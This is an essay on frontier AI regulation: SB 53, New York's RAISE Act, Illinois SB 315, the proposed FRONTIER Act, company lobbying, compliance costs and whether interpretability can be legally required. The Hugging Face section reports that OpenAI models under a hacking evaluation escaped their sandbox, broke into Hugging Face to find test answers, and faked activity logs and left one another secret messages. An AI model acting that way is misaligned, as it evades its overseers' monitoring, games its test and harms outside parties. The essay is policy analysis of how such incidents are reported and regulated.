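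An Illinois auditor would check that the monthly log reviews took place. The auditor could hardly fault the developer for not running probes, because the act does not set a standard for a good framework. *Show Your Work*, a paper from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, urges other states to set one. It also notes that the act relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" although auditors of AI companies still need to develop their methods.

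| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| Published documents | Safety framework, release reports | Safety framework, release reports | The same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
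| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the first prominent test of these incident rules. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look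 for the answers to the test. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official of the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (including theft) and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is deception by a model. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial loss was limited, so a report could have been mandatory only under the fourth category.

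Deception counts only if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to produce it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against each of these conditions. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence of concealment came in late August, when METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported after an investigation that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

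The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, which is narrower than KQED's report that it expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking on a set task. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. An agent that can break into a company on its own is more dangerous than one that can't, but nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes it more dangerous in that sense. The breach did limited damage and fell far short of mass casualties. Snow gave the state's view before METR published its findings, which are more relevant to deception than to the increase in catastrophic risk.

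According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers created the gap in 2025 when they chose to limit certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The other two states would not have closed it, because their definitions are identical to California's, as Arnold and Llerena note. A 72-hour reporting deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

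Even from a mandatory report, the state might have learned little. SB 53 requires the date of the incident, a short statement of what happened, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list details that would still be missing, such as how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether it had seen earlier warning signs. They recommend that developers report incidents that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or expose a security failure, whether or not anyone is harmed. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate.

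Broader wording would create other problems. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after the law passed, officials had still not settled the definition of a reportable incident.

OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, but it could still face enforcement. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation, and he could sue if OpenAI failed during the test to apply safeguards that its own framework promised. The penalty for that violation would be at most $1 million.

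### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It was still a bill in September, when Mission Local observed that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license inspectors.

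The bill uses California's computing threshold and sorts developers into tiers, with each tier also bearing the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Threshold over the preceding 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None beyond training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Release reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Safety framework, registration, yearly compliance audit, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
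| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed inspector |

The large tier's low revenue threshold would cover a company that spends heavily on research but sells little, which California's revenue test would exclude. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

The bill also drops most of the conditions that kept the Hugging Face breach out of SB 53. Loss of control and unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights both count as critical safety incidents, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours of learning the basic facts. It could still have disputed whether a model that breaks out of a test is out of control, because the bill does not define "loss of control".

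In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, though a company might dispute whether an existing state law is "new". The clause would also stop states from requiring developers to give auditors access to model weights, training data or source code for checks on catastrophic risk.

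### Enforcement through licensed inspectors

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The auditor would need expertise but no licence. A very large developer would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" (IVO) to assess continuously whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a duty to achieve a result, but regulators cannot measure that result as easily as a fairness gap in lending.

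To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that sets out its tests, measures and methods. The Under Secretary can revoke the licence if technical change makes the methods obsolete. The bill does not mention interpretability, but this rule could lead IVOs to use it. If probes became the best way to detect sabotage by a coding agent, an IVO that relied on output logs might have to adopt probes to keep its licence.

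The developer chooses and hires its inspector. For the yearly audit, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. For IVOs, the bill requires Commerce to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding within 180 days. An IVO that passed unsafe models could lose its licence unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, so it has a reason to record its doubts. The bill makes IVOs immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue one.

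An IVO is entitled to access unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The bill does not explicitly list weights or activations, although the EU's 2026 regulation does list weights, so a developer could argue that a particular assessment did not need them. The developer may also impose security and confidentiality rules on the IVO if they are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe any material limit on what it could see, so a refusal would at least be recorded.

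Suppose an IVO finds that the developer's monitor misses most of the sabotage that testers plant in the coding agent's work, and recommends adding probes. The procedure would run as follows:

- The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
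- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer files its response and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The developer could refuse to add the probes. The bill penalises a very large developer for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a report or misleading the government. Its list of violations does not include rejecting an IVO's recommendation, although Commerce may write rules on when a developer must make corrections. Until Commerce wrote such rules, a developer that refused would face an adverse opinion filed with the government, a possible extra assessment ordered by the Under Secretary and, in an extreme case, an emergency order.

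### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's power would cover even a coding agent used only inside the company that built it. EU law is less clear on this point, since lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models still in testing.

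The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and could skip advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Except for constitutional claims, the developer could go to court only after the final order, which would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

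An order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, weights or "internal representations". The last phrase is the bill's closest reference to activations, and it is there to stop a company from evading the order by training a copy.

Other federal proposals handle the power to block models differently. A leaked draft by Anthropic provided for registered evaluators but required the government to obtain a federal court order before blocking a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first. The evaluation bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, was also a draft.

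A law can also require testing without letting the government stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised a federal framework in which CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses the framework's deadline, the developer can release the model without a completed evaluation. The requirement would therefore have little force unless CAISI had enough staff and equipment to evaluate every model on time.

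### What a year-long violation could cost

The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and treats each day as a separate violation. A developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion that withheld records from its IVO for 365 days would face a maximum penalty of $365 million, or about 1.8% of turnover. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million for the same company.

| Rule | Maximum for a company with $20 billion turnover |
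|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million |
| Illinois SB 315, one repeat violation | $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation for 365 days | $365 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order for 365 days | $3.65 billion |

Whether the FRONTIER Act or EU law carries the heavier penalty depends on the company's size. For a company with a turnover of about $12.2 billion, a year of the act's daily penalties for one violation equals the EU's maximum. For smaller companies, the American penalty is heavier. A company with a turnover of $1 billion would risk $365 million under the FRONTIER Act but only about $30 million in Europe. Two simultaneous year-long violations of the act could cost $730 million.

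Daily penalties also give a company a reason to comply quickly. A developer that handed over the records after a week would risk $7 million. SB 53 has no daily multiplier, so delay doesn't increase the penalty unless the Attorney General can show separate violations. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that amount, and bad publicity would probably worry it more. All these figures are maximums, and a court could impose much less.

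### What the laws still need in order to work

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims. It calls this a critical first step but says California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Officials still have to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

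The approach has so far relied more on trust than on verification. SB 53 gives the state no inspectors, and its incident rule missed the summer's breakouts. Illinois's first audits will come only after January 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire an IVO would begin one year after Commerce licensed the first IVO able to take on work. If Commerce took the full 180 days to write its licensing rules, the duty could not begin until about a year and a half after the bill became law.

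Independent inspectors may also be hard to find. The people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them often move between governments, research groups and AI companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one co-author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress on how many licensed inspectors exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry.

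## Which companies object, and how heavy would the burden be?

By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each proposed some outside check on frontier developers, while Meta had rejected review before release and proposed no audits. The companies that accept a check still disagree about who may require it, what an inspector may see and whether a government may block a model. In 2023 and 2024, most large developers opposed having such duties at all. The dispute is now over duties that individual US states impose and the conditions on which companies will support a federal law.

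The companies have a good case against frequent reports that repeat one another. They have offered much less evidence that the burden would be heavy for a large developer or would help Chinese rivals.

### Opposition from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, EU legislators were still deciding how far the AI Act should cover general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which keeps a record of company lobbying, reports that OpenAI opposed strict obligations on models such as GPT-4 unless someone adapted them for a specific use. Google DeepMind wanted the law to target applications, and Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. If the law had targeted applications, the bank would have had duties for its loan-screening model, but the developer of the coding agent would have had few. Microsoft publicly proposed stricter rules in a 2023 blueprint, under which a new regulator would license powerful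 models and the data centres that train them. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares this blueprint with the later plans of Microsoft's rivals.

The next dispute was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large models. OpenAI argued that third-party evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic raised concerns at first, but its chief executive later said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, a 2025 commentary, criticises the bill for basing liability on "ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards".

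In March 2025, OpenAI proposed a deal to the federal government in which companies would voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute review their models, and the government could in return shield them from state rules on frontier model security. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

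OpenAI made a similar request to California that August, while the legislature was considering SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code and was already working with CAISI, the federal testing centre, so under this proposal the state's rules would have added almost nothing to its duties.

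The letter did not name SB 53, and the Future of Life Institute records no public stance on the bill from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, opposed the bill as too broad. Anthropic endorsed it but said federal law would be better than a "patchwork" of state rules. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI eventually endorsed California's law too.

### Who signed the EU Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole EU Code in 2025. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with outside evaluators, activations and chains of thought, and left out the chapters on transparency and copyright.

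### What changed in 2026

Anthropic was the first to change its position. It had supported only transparency laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained that nobody had known in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless compliance work and missed the real dangers. He now wanted qualified third parties to test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that presented unacceptable risks. He had changed his mind because models had become more dangerous, citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and did not argue that compliance had become cheaper.

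Google's narrower proposal from the same month, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), describes an industry-funded regulator under federal supervision. Once a year, auditors would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework. They would read a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, and report to the regulator in confidence. Under those terms, an auditor could not demand the coding agent's activations. Google expects audits against technical standards in the longer term. But its president of global affairs, Walker (2026), called the audits "voluntary", so it is unclear whether Google would accept a legal duty to undergo them now.

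OpenAI followed in July, when Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, said that state laws should contain a published safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. Incident reporting and third-party evaluation had been among OpenAI's reasons for opposing SB 1047 two years earlier. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, was "pleasantly surprised" that it had endorsed Illinois's audit rule. In September, Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported the audit duty in the FRONTIER Act, though the company supported only parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate of that kind.

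OpenAI's support has a condition. Lehane wants states to leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts, and these would surely include studies of a model's internals. The condition may explain a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the three companies could not agree on the proposal, though all favour audits in some form.

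By mid-July, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan. Constantin (2026) found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but not on the role of the federal government.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release and proposes instead that companies give the government partly trained models, and staff to help, during training. That could show officials more of a model's internals than Google's document audits would, but Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of external audits in his plan. They left xAI out of their comparison. xAI had sued over Colorado's AI Act, which the state replaced in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

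| Company | 2023 to 2025 | EU Code | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; asked California to accept other commitments in place of its own rules | Signed | Supports audits in state and federal law; wants technical reviews kept federal |
| Anthropic | Came round to SB 1047; endorsed SB 53 | Signed | Wants mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block models |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Signed | Proposes an industry-funded regulator and yearly audits of documents |
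| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Refused | Rejects review before release; offers access during training |
| Microsoft | Proposed licences in 2023 | Signed | No newer plan in the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues |
| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 | Signed one chapter | Challenged Colorado's AI Act in court |

### Reports that repeat one another

The German parliament's lobby register holds two detailed statements of the burden argument, both about the second draft of the EU Code. A group of model providers produced the longer one, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, and marked it confidential. They identify themselves only as "the companies endorsing this letter" and warn that it may not fully express each company's views. The shorter one, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, has no named author. These demands therefore can't be attributed to any particular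 company. The papers also share several passages almost word for word, so they don't count as two independent opinions.

The draft Code asked companies to assess every six months whether they were following their own safety frameworks. In the joint paper, the providers replied that the AI Office could learn this from reports they already had to submit, and that the assessments would "divert critical resources from actual risk mitigation efforts". They wanted to drop the assessments or at least make them annual. The shorter paper makes the same complaint, saying that safety engineers and researchers would have to spend time on "redundant documentation". It also objects to committing a fixed percentage of engineering hours, because a quota would discourage companies from automating the work. That objection is sound, since a regulator should care about what the work finds rather than how many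 hours it takes.

The providers also wanted to repeat evaluations only after a material change, rather than every six months. This would save work if the coding agent stayed the same. But even if its weights stayed the same, the developer might give it access to new systems, or outsiders might find a new way to manipulate it. A rule based on material changes would have to count these as material too.

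They also complained that the draft went beyond the AI Act. Their point about outside evaluators was reasonable, since the text of Article 55 does not explicitly require them. They wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged only where a company lacked the expertise and could not show that its model added no further risk. They called white-box access a "red line", citing security and intellectual property.

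Their argument about internal use was weaker. The joint paper calls it disproportionate to impose rules on providers that deploy their own models internally, because all deployers already have obligations under the Act. But the Act's main duties for deployers concern high-risk uses such as lending, which would not normally include a coding agent working on its developer's training systems. The proposal would therefore have left one of the most sensitive uses with little coverage.

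The final Code kept the updates every six months for the most capable models and the commitment to outside evaluators, though with exceptions. Five large companies signed it anyway. They evidently found the remaining burden bearable, or lighter than the work of proving compliance without the Code.

### How much extra work is it?

Large developers were already doing part of what the new laws require. Google's paper acknowledges that most frontier labs have safety frameworks, and companies were publishing model cards before any law required it. For these companies, the framework duty in SB 53 mainly makes an existing practice enforceable by the Attorney General.

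OpenAI's letter to Newsom supports the same conclusion. Lehane wrote that the EU Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". He was arguing against duplication, but if the requirements are similar, a company that has met one set has done much of the work for the other. California could reduce the remaining duplication by accepting the document a company sends to the EU. OpenAI asked the state to accept a company's signature on the Code instead, which would have saved more paperwork but left California with fewer promises of its own to enforce.

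The new work is in audits, incident deadlines and continuing evaluation. Probes take little compute, but people would still have to investigate the alerts. If the developer sold the coding agent to other businesses, it might not be able to see their data. The joint paper raises this problem and suggests scanning tools that customers run themselves.

### What the cost estimates measure

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

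About $561 billion of the estimate, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, not compliance costs. The estimate also isn't specific to frontier safety. The same analysis counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but only three states had a frontier law of the kind described above by the end of 2026. Even if the estimate were right, it would not show what an Illinois audit costs or how many engineers it occupies.

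The financial burden would depend heavily on a company's size. Suppose compliance took 20 full-time specialists at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with revenue of $20 billion. These numbers are invented, and the loss of scarce staff could matter more than the expense. If a company had 100 safety engineers and assigned 20 of them to compliance, it would lose a fifth of their time for other work. It could hire other people to write the reports, but engineers would still have to supply and check the results.

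Most start-ups would not face this burden. Lehane warned in July 2026 that a patchwork of state laws would drain resources "especially at start-ups and small companies". But the main duties in California and Illinois apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Utah's HB 286, a failed 2026 bill, would have used the same threshold. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act has a lower revenue threshold, but its duties for large developers also depend on a spending test that a small firm would not meet.

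Computing thresholds are less reliable. Google argues that the number of training operations is both too broad and too narrow a measure of risk, and wants a test based on what a model can do. The joint paper objects that more and more models will pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter agree with the companies on this.

### Can a company obey 50 state laws at once?

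At a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026, CCIA president Matt Schruers argued on the industry's behalf that states could define AI products differently, that the costs would fall hardest on small businesses, and that some services might leave a state altogether. His best example was online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

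The frontier safety laws do not yet conflict in this way. A company that meets the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois also meets California's usual, longer one, and the audit Illinois requires breaks no rule elsewhere. OpenAI has praised the three states for aligning their laws, and its "reverse federalism" strategy depends on persuading more states to copy them.

The burden could still grow. If Massachusetts required an evaluation every four months and ten other states each required their own auditor and format, a company could comply with them all but would repeat much of the work. States could avoid most of that repetition by accepting one another's audits. If two state laws contradicted each other, or a state law contradicted a federal one, a court or Congress would have to resolve the conflict. At the same debate, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued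 that ordinary legal rules could resolve direct conflicts between state and federal requirements without a broad override.

### Would Chinese rivals gain?

Lehane wrote in his letter to Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors. He compared the situation to the Space Race and asked readers to imagine California holding back its aerospace industry with rules. Zuckerberg has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead.

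The strength of the competition argument depends on the duty. Publishing a framework or reporting an accident hardly delays a model, but review before release can. The EU Code's 20 business days for most evaluations are about equal to the month-long delay Zuckerberg fears. A developer could shorten the delay by giving evaluators access while it runs its own tests, though it might then have to repeat some of the work on the final version. A government order blocking a model would cause a far longer delay, so the competition argument deserves the most weight there.

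Lehane gives no evidence of an actual loss in either his letter or his 2026 essay. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when he published the essay, but he did not mention any release that it had delayed. Anthropic faces the same Chinese competitors as OpenAI and Meta but asked for mandatory testing. It has also suggested an arms-control treaty with China to slow AI systems that improve themselves.

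Competition can even be a reason for a legal duty. A developer that voluntarily delays a model for a month of outside tests may lose customers to an American rival that doesn't. A law that binds both companies removes that disadvantage, but not against rivals outside its jurisdiction.

### One federal rule

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It can work as a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or as a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. Companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws usually want a ceiling, because a floor would still let each state add requirements.

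Critics suspect that companies asking for a single federal rule want fewer rules overall, and the early proposals gave them reason to. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed replacing binding state rules with voluntary federal reviews. Congress then considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither the moratorium nor the order set a federal safety standard to replace the state laws.

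The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with audits of the largest developers every six months. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His point is strongest for internal monitoring, because a method could become reliable or obsolete in well under three years.

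The industry's political spending adds to the suspicion. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's president and the investment firm a16z have backed super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. These groups were spending heavily to promote a national framework that would override state rules, while OpenAI was asking California to strengthen its law. Stan concludes that the company cares who writes the rules, not which level of government adopts them. A president's donations are not company policy, but lawmakers who face the spending may not distinguish between the two.

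But a single federal rule need not be weak. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would restrict the states, but it would also assign the largest developers a licensed inspector and let the government suspend a model, which no state law does. This trade is good for safety if the federal duties are stronger than what states would otherwise adopt and if Congress can update them. The second condition is harder to meet because Congress has been slow to pass any AI law.

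Even Anthropic struggled to apply this test. In June 2026, it wrote that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. In October, its leaked draft bill turned out to override some state laws, including California's. The draft would let a court suspend a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

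Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to revise the text so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. He added that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left the states unconstrained. The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had always set as its condition for preemption.

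After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, published an outline on 19 November of a new version that would set federal minimums and let states impose stricter rules. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, which is close to what the coding agent does. OpenAI endorsed the audit duty when the bill would still have preempted state rules. Its position on the same duty without preemption will show how much its support depended on that provision.

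## Is interpretability too immature to be required by law?

Interpretability is too immature for a law to make companies explain how a frontier model works, because competent analysts can study the same model and reach contradictory explanations. This objection does not rule out requiring companies to disclose what they have tried. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the objection most clearly, proposed such a requirement in April 2025. Research published since then supports his view that it is too early to require explanations. The evidence that looking inside a model helps to find faults is promising but limited.

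### Amodei's objection

Amodei argued in his essay on interpretability that the "brain scan" he hoped for was still too undeveloped for governments to require, and that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

The objection is strong because a legal duty must specify something a company can do and a regulator can check. Regulators can require a crash test because engineers agree on the speed, the barrier and the measurements. Suppose a law required the developer of the coding agent to scan its model for deception. The developer would have to choose the method, the layers, the inputs and how strong a signal must be to count as a finding. A regulator would have no accepted grounds for rejecting those choices, so a token study would satisfy the law as well as a serious one. The developer could then present a clean scan as proof of safety.

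A scan might miss most of the concepts in a model, judging by Amodei's own figures. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers use a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons that each match one recognisable concept. They call these combinations features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts, and a tendency to deceive might not have been among them.

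Amodei meant his objection to be temporary. He opposed a mandate "at least at this stage" and bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to have no idea how such systems worked.

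In the meantime, he wanted a disclosure law, which would let companies learn from one another and let the public see which of them behaved more responsibly.

### What he has asked for since

By June 2026, Amodei wanted the law to require outside testing of the most capable models. He doesn't mention interpretability in the essay where he proposes this, so he neither repeats nor withdraws his earlier objection.

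The 2025 and 2026 positions are compatible if the law specifies which risks to test for and leaves the method to the evaluator. But loss of control is one of the four risks on Amodei's list, and in 2025 he explained that a model's behaviour is poor evidence about deception because a deceptive model may behave well whenever someone tests it. He compared relying on its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. An evaluator might therefore need interpretability to carry out a test that Amodei wants to make compulsory.

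He went further on 30 November 2026 by proposing five rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, summarises them. None of the rules in that summary names a method for studying a model's internals. One would give evaluators the same access as employees, which would allow them to use such methods. Another would let the authorities block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. To apply that rule, somebody would have to measure whether the safeguards had kept up, and Amodei's own argument about deception implies that the model's outputs alone would not show this.

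### When analysts explain the same model differently

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures the problem most directly. It studies whether two analysts with the same model and software would file the same explanation. The paper examines circuits, the sets of connections that carry out one task inside a network. OpenAI's components for closing quotation marks, described earlier, form one such circuit.

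The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It had to complete sentences of the type "After Ana and Ben sat down, Ben passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Ana". To find the components responsible, an analyst can also run an altered sentence, in which Ana passes the salt and the answer is "Ben". The analyst then copies one component's activations from the original run into the altered run. If the model's answer moves back towards "Ana", the component probably matters. Its importance is

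*S*(altered run with the copied activations) − *S*(altered run),

where *S* is a score for the answer "Ana". Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that the ranking of the important components can change with the choice of score, and that an unsuitable altered sentence can produce false signals.

Mahale varied seven choices of this kind, including how to disable the rest of the network, how to score what remains and how strong a connection must be to count. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could have defended any of them. Together, the options gave 18,480 combinations. One of the software's seven search objectives crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit passed the threshold, so Mahale compared the remaining 7,561.

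A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under Annex IV of the AI Act. The statement gave the part of the network that did most of the work and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed. Mahale then calculated how often two analysts who picked different combinations would file different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1),

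where *N* is the number of explanations and *nᵢ* is the number that produce statement *i*. If six of ten analysts wrote "early layers" and four wrote "late layers", the flip rate would be 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%.

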